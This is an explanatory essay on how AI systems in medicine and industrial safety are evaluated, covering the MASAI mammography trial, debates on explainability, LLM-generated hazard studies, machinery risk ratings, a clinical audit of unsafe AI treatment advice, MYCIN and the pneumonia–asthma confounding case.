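95% interval ≈ 0.88 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.1515) to 0.88 × e^(1.96 × 0.1515) ≈ 0.65 to 1.18

The upper end, 1.18, is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its standard for "not worse". With a margin of 15%, it would have failed on the same data. Accepting a possible increase of up to 18% makes sense mainly because the new method saves radiologists so much time, and how much risk that saving justifies is a value judgement.

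The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The p-value was 0.41, which means that if AI made no difference, about four in ten trials of this size would still produce a gap at least this large. A rougher calculation supports the same conclusion. The difference between two counts like 82 and 93 typically varies by about √(82 + 93), or 13, through chance alone, and the observed difference was 11.

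In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel called the trial's reduction in interval cancers nonsignificant. Many other accounts were less careful and reported it as a finding. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced a 12% reduction in its headline, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* listed "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" among the results. Hall (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in a trade press article, *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*.

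The company and the university also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of the aggressive subtypes. Gommers and colleagues give the counts, 43 and 59, only descriptively. The same approximation puts the ratio between about 0.49 and 1.08, so this result is also compatible with no difference.

The reduction may still be real, but a trial that found the same rates would have needed more than five times as many women to exclude a ratio of 1. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a larger trial has begun in England, in which nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years.

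Sensitivity did differ significantly (p = 0.031), which seems odd when the interval cancers did not. The explanation lies in how researchers calculate it here, as cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338/431). Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 65 more cancers than the other group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The rest are cancers that would have surfaced after the two years or never, and only finding the former is a benefit. Later screening rounds can help to separate the two, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers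 to find in those rounds.

### What the trial tested

The trial compared two ways for radiologists to work and did not test software reading scans alone. The radiologists often overruled the system. They were told to recall all the women whose scans had the extra flag, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. If they had recalled them all, false alarms would have risen sharply.

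The result also comes from one programme, one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Most of the sixteen radiologists who read the scans were very experienced, and Swedish programmes recall few women by international standards. The product has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). This suggests that the newer version would do at least as well, but the study was not a trial.

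The result also does not carry over to other uses of AI in screening. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial in which a different AI tool selects women with clear mammograms but high risk scores, who are then randomly assigned to have an MRI scan or not. If that trial succeeds, it would be evidence for offering extra MRI scans but would not show that one reading of each mammogram is enough.

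Radiologists in the MASAI trial could see very little of how the AI reached its scores. A radiologist might see an overall score of 10 and a circle with the number 84 around a small, star-shaped mass. The circle shows her where to look, and she can judge the mass herself. But she cannot tell from either number what in the image raised the score, and a scan that scores 6 comes with no marks.

### Whether proven accuracy is enough

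The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should accept AI systems whose reasoning people can't follow if tests show that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved the theory false. In London's view, a hospital that picks a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning will miss more disease and order more needless tests. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate.

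Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts London's premise that only outcomes count for the sake of argument, but replies that a person usually stands between the system's answer and the final decision. That person has to accept the answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is hard without reasons. In one experiment he cites, people had help from a system that was 86% accurate in judging whether hotel reviews were fake. They got 53.9% right, while people without help got 55.5% right, because those with help usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

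Buijsman's second point concerns mistakes that are discovered later. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The cause of that error is easy to guess, but most errors are subtler, and engineers who don't know what caused one will struggle to prevent the next. A patient who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know what it was based on. Buijsman admits that current explanation methods have mostly failed to improve people's decisions in experiments, so his argument depends partly on better methods being developed.

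MASAI's results support London's view for the decision the trial studied. The system gave the readers no reasons, yet they neither ignored it nor followed it blindly, and they found more cancers with hardly any more false alarms. Buijsman concedes that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that improves results despite these difficulties. He doubts that this will happen often when people must directly follow or overrule a system's answer. MASAI is a counterexample, since its designers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score to influence how they read.

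Screening may be an unusually easy case, though. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at the spot, and women who are recalled get further tests, so their diagnosis rests on a pathologist's report and not on the score. This fits Buijsman's proposal to give opaque systems roles that leave people able to explain the final decision without them. A woman with a clear result lacks this safeguard. More than nine in ten scans in the AI group had only one reader because the score was below 10, and if a woman with such a scan later develops cancer, nobody can tell her why the software rated it as it did.

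The trial also can't show that reasons would have been useless, because no group received them. They might have helped with invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists in the AI group found fewer of these than radiologists in the other group did (31 versus 40), although they found more invasive cancers overall. The difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues consider whether the software tends to give these tumours low scores, and note that an earlier retrospective study doesn't support the idea. Engineers can't currently read off what the network responds to, so researchers have to wait for more cases instead of examining the question directly.

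Trust may also change over time. Detection was about 20% higher with AI among the first 80,033 women and 29% higher in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' growing trust in the system may be part of the reason for the increase. Such trust helps while the software performs well, but it could delay the discovery of a fault after an update or a change of machine. The comparison with drugs is weakest here because Transpara, unlike aspirin, changes over time.

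London's argument also depends on outcomes that researchers can count. MASAI took more than 100,000 women and at least two years of follow-up to record 175 interval cancers, just enough to exclude a 20% increase. Researchers cannot run a similar trial that assigns 100,000 chemical plants to hazard studies with or without AI and compares the number of explosions.

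## Expert judgement where outcomes are missing

Evaluators cannot check most hazard studies against outcomes, because the accidents in them are rare and engineers act to prevent them. If analysts warn that a reactor will burst when its cooling fails, the company may fit a relief valve and an automatic shutdown. The reactor then stays intact whether or not the warning was correct.

Evaluators therefore usually compare an AI system's hazard assessments with an expert's own assessment, a panel's ratings or the rules of a written standard, any of which may be wrong. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives three reasons why safety analysis has no single right answer. First, the severity of a failure depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia. Second, nobody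 can verify before a product is in use that an analysis lists every way the product could cause harm. Third, experienced engineers legitimately differ, so five of them would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine into an accident) for the same system.

### Hazard studies written by language models

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers goes through a plant one pipe or vessel at a time. For each, they combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure, and ask what would happen. Suppose a pipe carries cooling water to a reactor whose contents give off heat. The guide word "no" applied to flow gives the deviation "no flow", and the team fills in a row of its worksheet:

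| Deviation | Causes | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow of cooling water | Pump stops; valve left closed; filter blocked | Reactor overheats, pressure rises, vessel may burst | Low-flow alarm; relief valve | Add a device that stops the chemical feed when cooling fails |

The team then considers "less flow", "reverse flow" and so on before moving to the next pipe. This takes a long time, which makes automation attractive.

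Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same plant diagram and prompt. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long without human help, and the researchers compared these with a worksheet prepared by experts. F1 scores combine the share of the generated content that matches the experts' worksheet with the share of the experts' worksheet that the generated content covers. All four models scored above 86%, so their worksheets closely resembled the experts'. But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, meaning roughly that they made sense as accounts of what could go wrong.

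The two results are compatible because hazard worksheets reuse a small vocabulary. A row that lists a pump from a different pipe as the cause of the loss of cooling shares nearly all its words with the correct row, but an engineer who acted on it would protect the wrong equipment. Similarity to an expert's text is therefore a poor measure of accuracy for this task, and reporting only the F1 scores would have been very misleading.

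The low share of valid scenarios also limits how much work the models save. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37% were valid, the top of the range, an engineer would have to find and discard about 21 to keep 13. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, so checking would account for nearly all the expense. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

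The models' safeguards were mostly procedural. For the cooling pipe, a procedural safeguard might be an instruction to check the pump every hour, which gives no protection if the operator is too busy elsewhere to do it. An engineered safeguard would stop the chemical feed automatically.

Validity covers only the scenarios a model wrote down. A worksheet could contain ten valid scenarios and omit the one that later destroys the plant. Comparing the worksheet with one written by experts can reveal omissions, but only of hazards the experts thought of. It can also penalise a model for identifying a real hazard that the experts missed.

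Other researchers have asked experts to judge the output directly. *AI-assisted HAZOP* describes an experiment in which system experts reviewed a model's results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two other kinds of hazard analysis alone and found weaknesses in both models' work. Siddique cites one study in which 64% of a model's responses contained useful information and another in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT listed needed to be corrected by an expert. These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because "useful", "valid" and "needing no correction" are different standards, and a response can contain something useful while being mostly wrong.

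### Performance levels for machinery

Some safety judgements follow a written rule, which removes part of the disagreement. ISO 13849-1 is an international standard for control systems that keep machines safe, such as the circuit that stops a press when somebody opens its guard. Designers must determine a required performance level, from a to e, for each safety function. Level e requires the greatest risk reduction and costs the most to build.

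Designers find the level by answering three questions. Severity is S1 if the injury would normally heal and S2 if it would be permanent or fatal. Exposure is F1 if people are seldom or briefly in danger and F2 if they are in danger often or for long periods. Avoidance is P1 if a person could escape under certain conditions and P2 if escape is scarcely possible. The standard's risk graph converts the answers into a level:

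| Severity | Exposure | P1: can avoid | P2: can scarcely avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: slight | F1: seldom | a | b |
| S1: slight | F2: frequent | b | c |
| S2: serious | F1: seldom | c | d |
| S2: serious | F2: frequent | d | e |

For example, a maintenance worker who sets up a machine might suffer a burn from an electric arc. If the burn would be slight (S1), the work is infrequent (F1) and the worker could hardly avoid the arc (P2), the level is b. If the burn could cause permanent injury, the level rises to d. In general, a change in severity moves the level by two steps, and a change in either of the other answers moves it by one.

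The arc comes from a set of 7,800 machine hazards used in *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), which tested whether six language models could assign the right level. One hundred descriptions used the standard's own terms for severity, exposure and avoidance. In another 100, an engineer gave the same information in everyday language, such as "hands inside a nip area during setup". Each model assessed every description five times with each of six prompts. Some prompts contained the rules of the risk graph, some contained step-by-step reasoning instructions, and some also included similar hazards from a database with their correct levels.

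When the prompt included the rules, every model assigned at least 92% of levels correctly on the descriptions in standard wording, though elsewhere the paper gives the lowest result as 99%. With step-by-step instructions but no rules, accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini. With neither, o3-mini scored 45%. Adding step-by-step instructions to the rules made the answers slower and generally no more accurate. On the engineer's descriptions, accuracy without the rules was up to 30 percentage points lower, but including the rules recovered most of the loss.

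This is probably because a model must answer the three questions and then convert the answers into a letter. The step-by-step prompt guided the model through the questions but didn't include the risk graph, so it could answer all three correctly and still choose the wrong letter. With the graph in the prompt, it only had to answer the questions, and the descriptions in standard wording practically contained the answers.

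Examples from the database helped some models and harmed others. On the engineer's descriptions, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 99% with rules and examples, but DeepSeek Reasoner reached only 72%. In the cases the paper traced, the most common error came from an example that described escape as "scarcely possible". Models that were also reasoning step by step applied this description to the new hazard and answered P2 instead of the correct P1, which raised the level from b to c or from d to e. This error leads to an unnecessarily expensive control system, while the opposite error leaves workers with too little protection. The accuracy score counts both errors equally, so the paper also reports how many level e hazards each model identified. With the rules alone and standard wording, all six models identified every level e hazard.

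These results are strong evidence that the models can apply a rule they are given, but much weaker evidence that they can assess machines. The reference levels came from applying the risk graph to severity, exposure and avoidance values already in each description. Someone had therefore decided before the test whether a worker could really escape, which is the hard part in practice. Where a description states the three values outright, a few lines of ordinary code would give the right level every time, and an engineer could follow every step. The paper recommends using a model to extract the values and the risk graph to determine the level.

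The margins of error are also too narrow for this purpose. The margins for accuracy show how much the results varied when a model assessed the same 100 descriptions five times. They give little indication of how accurate it would be on new machines, and a single engineer wrote all the descriptions in everyday language. If 15 of the 100 hazards were at level e, a model that caught all 15 could still miss nearly one in five in the long run, by the 3/n rule.

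### Right diagnoses reached by unsafe steps

Hospital records give the final diagnosis, but they don't show what would have happened if doctors had followed a model's advice on the second day of a patient's stay. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used clinicians' judgement to evaluate such advice. They presented 300 cases to AI systems in stages: 96 admissions to a cardiology ward in China, 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV (a database of US hospital records), and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT (a public collection). Seven systems worked on the Chinese cases and four on the others.

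At each stage, or checkpoint, a system received the test results available by that day and its own earlier decisions, but not the opinions or plans of the patient's doctors. It then had to recommend tests and treatment and say whether the patient should stay in hospital. At the last checkpoint it also gave a final diagnosis. Raters scored every decision on two scales, which run in opposite directions:

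| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Not the best choice, but defensible | Mild: minor or easily reversed |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate: for example, a harmful delay in treatment |
| 3 | (not used) | Severe: could lead to death or permanent injury |

The validity and harm scales are separate because a decision can be bad without being dangerous. An unjustified blood test may be unacceptable but harmless, and a defensible operation can carry a moderate risk. A decision receives the validity score of its worst element and the harm score of its most dangerous one, and anything important that the system left out counts as an element. Chen and colleagues call a decision potentially unsafe if its harm score is 2 or 3.

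Suppose a system assesses a patient with chest pain and fails to recommend an anti-clotting drug on the first day. On the third day, a scan shows a narrowed artery, and the system correctly diagnoses coronary artery disease. A test of final diagnoses would count this as a success, although the patient could have had a heart attack in the meantime.

A language model scored all the decisions, and clinicians scored a sample of 300 trajectories, each of which is one system's path through one case. Three of ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision independently, and the middle score counted. If their scores were far apart, or if one of them disputed a critical treatment, a senior physician decided. The researchers weighted the sample so that it represented all 1,289 trajectories. The clinicians' ratings gave these results:

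| Source | Correct diagnoses reached through a potentially unsafe decision | 95% interval | Correct diagnoses reached through an unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% | 24.3% |

"Correct" here means that clinicians accepted the final diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in an estimated 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those trajectories included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure clinicians recorded on the Chinese ward was leaving out an urgent action (42% of failures). Premature conclusions about the diagnosis made up 15%. The share of potentially unsafe decisions was 23% at admission and 29% at the last checkpoint before discharge.

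The 55.2% describes whole hospital stays, and longer stays offer more opportunities for error. If each of four decisions had an independent 25% chance of being unsafe, 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of stays would include at least one unsafe decision. More than half of stays can therefore include an unsafe decision even when most individual decisions are safe. Length may also explain part of the difference between the sources, since MIMIC-IV cases averaged 5.8 checkpoints and ASCENT cases averaged 2.7. But long stays can't account for the whole 55.2%, because 40.5% of the Chinese trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis already had a potentially unsafe decision at admission or the next checkpoint.

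No patient received the recommended treatment, so these are rates of potential harm. The researchers didn't rate the decisions of the patients' own doctors on the same scales. Some of those decisions would surely have scored 2 or 3 too, and without that comparison nobody can tell whether following the systems' advice would have made patients less safe. But the audit shows that a final diagnosis is weak evidence about the quality of the advice that came before it.

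### What happened after a correction

Chen and colleagues also tested whether feedback could return a system to safe decisions after an error. They took 150 trajectories up to the first error the AI judge had flagged, then replayed the next two checkpoints with different kinds of feedback. One kind included only a notice that the decision was not accepted and an instruction to reconsider. Another gave the problem, the corrected action and the medical reason. Clinicians rated the results without knowing which feedback the system had received.

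| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reconsider" only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the advice without correcting it worked little better than giving no feedback. This matters for hospitals that plan to rely on doctors to reject an AI system's advice, because the system may repeat the mistake. The same correction in ordinary prose worked about as well as the structured version (72.6%), so the benefit came from the correction's content rather than its format.

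New problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after corrections than after bare rejections (interval 1.9 to 19.1), though the evidence for this increase is weaker than the evidence for the repairs. Out of 100 corrected errors, about 74 disappeared. Of those 74 cases, 40 then stayed safe over both checkpoints, 21 were followed by a new potentially unsafe problem, and in 13 the next decision was still not defensible.

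The researchers suspect that systems keep following a correction after new test results have made it out of date. Annotators judged that only 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own, so bad advice cannot explain most of the new problems. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after corrections and 13% after bare rejections. This difference fits the researchers' explanation, but with 150 cases the shares correspond to only about ten problems after corrections and about four after bare rejections.

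A language model drafted the corrections, and annotators considered 72% of them clinically valid. Hospital doctors might write better corrections, or might be too busy to write any. The clinicians also confirmed only 84 of the 150 original errors, which shows how often they disagreed with the AI judge about what counts as a mistake. The results for those 84 errors were similar to the overall results.

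### How much experts agree

The share of cases on which two raters agree can exaggerate how much they have in common, because some agreement happens by chance. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each call 25 of 100 decisions unsafe and give the same verdict on 70. If each had picked 25 at random, they would have agreed on an average of 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.20. The doctors flagged only 10 of the same decisions, and each flagged 15 that the other considered safe.

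The clinicians in Chen and colleagues' audit agreed little on harm. In a pilot study, all ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Multi-rater kappa was 0.28 on whether there was an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable. In the main study, a similar statistic was 0.63 for final diagnoses, 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm. Expert agreement is therefore a reasonable reference standard for diagnoses in this audit but an unreliable one for harm, on which the audit's main finding is based.

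Taking the middle of three scores reduces the influence of any one rater but doesn't make the question they were asked clearer. A different panel could have produced a figure noticeably different from 55.2%. The published interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it reflects only which trajectories were sampled. The senior physicians who settled the widest disagreements had co-written the paper and helped define the criteria. They didn't know which system had made each decision, so they could hardly have favoured one, but they could have applied a stricter standard than other physicians would.

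Using an AI judge instead would make the ratings consistent but not necessarily right. The judge, a version of the Qwen language model, agreed fairly well with the clinicians on final diagnoses (κ = 0.54), but agreement was lowest on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (κ = 0.21). Across all three sources, the judge rated decisions potentially unsafe more often than the clinicians did (50% compared with 23.5%). The clinicians gave a lower score to 71% of the decisions it rated severe.

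The measured rate of unsafe decisions also depends on which model acts as judge. Two other models rated a quarter of the freely available systems' trajectories on the Chinese cases. GPT-6.1 Sol found a potentially unsafe decision behind 74.5% of acceptable diagnoses, and GLM-4.7-Flash behind 60%. The original judge's figures for the same trajectories were 98% and 96.8%. All three models found that unsafe decisions were common, but a hospital that used an AI judge to decide whether a system met a safety limit could get a different answer by changing the judge. Having clinicians check a random sample, as Chen and colleagues did, at least shows how far the judge's ratings differ from theirs.

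### Ratings made in hindsight

People who know how a case ended tend to judge earlier decisions more harshly. If a rater knows that a patient had a blocked artery, a decision not to repeat a normal heart test looks careless, although it may have been reasonable at the time. In the clinical audit, the researchers told all the raters the patient's final diagnosis so that the raters would notice risks the doctors had missed.

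To limit the bias, the researchers showed annotators the evidence one checkpoint at a time and didn't let them change a rating after moving on. They told the AI judge that a system need not name the disease before the evidence supported it, and that a high harm score required a believable way this patient could have been harmed. These precautions probably helped, but nobody rated the decisions without knowing the diagnosis, so the audit can't show how much bias remained. A second panel that didn't know the diagnosis could have measured it.

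Hindsight can also affect the systems under test. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Chinese cases, this time showing five of the systems all the test results from the start, as many medical benchmarks do. The AI judge found 77.8% of final diagnoses acceptable, almost the same as when the results arrived in stages (77.4%). But 88.7% of trajectories now included a decision that was unacceptable given what was known at the time, up from 55.3%. In about half of the decisions before the final checkpoint, the systems explicitly relied on results that didn't yet exist. At admission, some ordered fewer urgent tests and more treatments than before, apparently because they could already see what the tests would show. A benchmark of this kind can therefore give a system credit for the correct diagnosis without showing how it would behave with a real patient.

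### Agreement after experts have helped

Expert agreement is least informative when the experts helped produce the answer. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) used ChatGPT to identify and assess the hazards of motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses. ChatGPT revised its output using feedback from a safety expert. The revised results agreed completely with the existing reference assessments for all four machines.

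Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but it was responding to small, unconscious movements of people who knew the answer. The complete agreement in Iyenghar's study has the same problem. If an expert keeps correcting a model until its answer is right, the result shows that the expert knew the answer and that the model could follow corrections, but not what the model would have produced for a machine whose hazards nobody had yet assessed.

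The result is still useful for a company that wants to know whether an expert and ChatGPT can complete an assessment together. Iyenghar reports average ratings of 4.95 out of 5 for time efficiency and 4.7 for accuracy, and ChatGPT also suggested hazards that were not in the reference assessments. But evaluators would have to score ChatGPT's first draft, before anyone commented on it, to measure its own accuracy. They would also need an expert to assess similar machines without ChatGPT to measure what it adds.

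The order of work can also affect the expert's judgement. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their time (60% to 70%, by Siddique's estimate rather than measurement) checking what it contains and too little looking for what it omits. The same concern applies to reference standards. An expert who has already read a model's worksheet may overlook the same hazards as the model, and the two will then agree because both missed them. Siddique proposes that people and the AI system work separately and that a lead analyst combine the results afterwards. In an evaluation, experts should therefore finish the reference worksheet before they see the model's.

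## Models whose reasoning can be read directly

The experts in those studies mostly judged finished answers, but some systems also let people check the steps, because the steps a person reads are the ones the program carries out. A record of those steps is almost by definition faithful to how the program reached its answer, although the reasoning can still be wrong about the world. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began building in 1972 to advise doctors on serious infections, is one of the best-documented examples.

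### MYCIN's rules and explanations

Doctors often have to prescribe antibiotics before a laboratory has identified the bacterium. The MYCIN program narrowed down the candidates with if-then rules that its builders obtained from specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give Rule 009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a group that includes one cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a degree of belief in the conclusion when both conditions hold, not a frequency measured on patients.

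MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could name one. Rule 003 required the organism's category, so finding the category became a new goal. Rule 037 could supply the category, but it required information on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could establish that, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer.

Instead of answering a question from MYCIN, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed Rule 037, listing the conditions it had already established (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) separately from the missing one. Typing WHY again led one level up, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The doctor could type HOW to move down the chain and see how MYCIN had established a fact. For the organism's ability to live without oxygen, it cited Rule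 027. For the stain result, it printed "You said so" and the question number. Every chain therefore ended in a rule or in something the doctor had entered.

Two features made this possible. The builders wrote all the rules with about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. The program also recorded every goal, every rule it tried and why any rule failed, so it could explain why it had not reached a different conclusion.

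Even so, MYCIN's explanations were not guaranteed to be faithful. The part that answered questions relied on the programmers' understanding of the code that ran the rules, which they had built into it, and did not read that code itself. If they had changed one part without the other, the answers could have become false.

The rules also left out the medical knowledge behind them. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules' links between findings and diagnoses were condensed from models of disease, and that only those models could justify them. For example, the rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug didn't mention that the two reinforce each other against *Pseudomonas* bacteria. A doctor could see which rule had produced the advice but would have to look elsewhere to check whether the rule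 was sound.

### How specialists rated its advice

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, tested whether the advice was good. A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less experienced doctors or students, and the doctors who had originally treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one author was a computer program.

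| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Specialist in training | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |
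| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, and the Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. But MYCIN beat the best of these specialists by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but the low scores of the student and the junior doctor could largely explain that result. The results are good evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on such cases, but weak evidence that it performed better.

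The raters also disagreed. In one case, four prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it depends on the organism laboratories eventually identified, but it doesn't penalise unnecessary drugs. The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable cause, partly because they often prescribed several antibiotics at once. None of these figures measures the explanations, which the raters never saw.

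### Adding up a risk

MYCIN's builders had to get each rule from an expert. An additive risk score can take its numbers from patient records instead, and a person can still read how it reaches its result. Every feature of a patient adds to or subtracts from a total, usually measured in log-odds. If p is the probability of death, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so zero means 50% and negative numbers mean less than 50%. Here is an invented score for a patient with pneumonia:

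| Term | Contribution | Running total | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Old age | +1.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Low blood pressure | +1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Asthma | −0.7 | −1.2 | 23% |

The last step converts the total into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23

The table shows the model's entire calculation, so it also serves as the trace. A doctor can see that low blood pressure contributes most, and that asthma lowers the patient's predicted risk from 38% to 23%. This should worry anyone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

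### An error that fitted the records

In the 1990s, a US research project tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight models trained on data from 9,847 hospital patients and tested on another 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died. The models included a neural network, an additive score fitted by logistic regression, and a program that learned if-then rules from the records. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives one of the rule-learning program's simpler rules: a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low risk.

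*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals knew they were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) pointed out in a talk.

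Testing the model on other patients from the same records couldn't have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Removing the rule would probably have made the measured accuracy slightly worse. The rule would become dangerous when doctors used the prediction to decide whom to treat. If a hospital admitted only patients with a risk above 30%, it would send that patient home because of the asthma term in the invented score, without the treatment that had made asthma look protective.

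Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient who is very unlikely to die when treated in hospital is also very unlikely to die when treated at home. Their records covered only hospital patients, and they considered it unethical to test the assumption by sending people home at random. The assumption failed for asthma. Caruana (2022) notes that the same model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

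The neural network was the most accurate model in the project. On one dataset it had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but could not find out what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

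### What the later model revealed

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records about twenty years later with a more flexible additive model. Its score for age follows a curve that is flat up to age 50 and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, whereas an ordinary additive score might add the same amount for every extra year. The model also has terms for ten pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a person can read as coloured grids. The pneumonia model has 56 terms in total.

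These graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspect that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The rule learner hadn't revealed either of the two new patterns in the 1990s, although people could read its rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suggests that the old neural network had probably learned a similar pattern for chest pain. That is plausible because the network had the same data, but he inferred it without testing the network.

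The graph for heart rate showed a different problem. The records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. If a doctor entered a real reading of 80, the model would use a part of the curve where it had no data.

Finding a faulty term doesn't show what should replace it. Removing the asthma term from the invented score raises the risk to 38%, while changing it from −0.7 to +0.7 raises it to 55%. The records aren't enough to determine which is right, because they don't show how asthma patients fare with ordinary care. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not solve the problem either, because other features that often occur with asthma, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect. A doctor has to judge the correction, which then has to be tested in a later study.

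### Readable steps in neural systems

Additive models need inputs that already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. An X-ray is only a grid of brightness values, so some newer designs use a neural network to turn the image into terms a person understands. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to predict named features first, then produce the answer from those features alone. For a knee X-ray, the features might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint.

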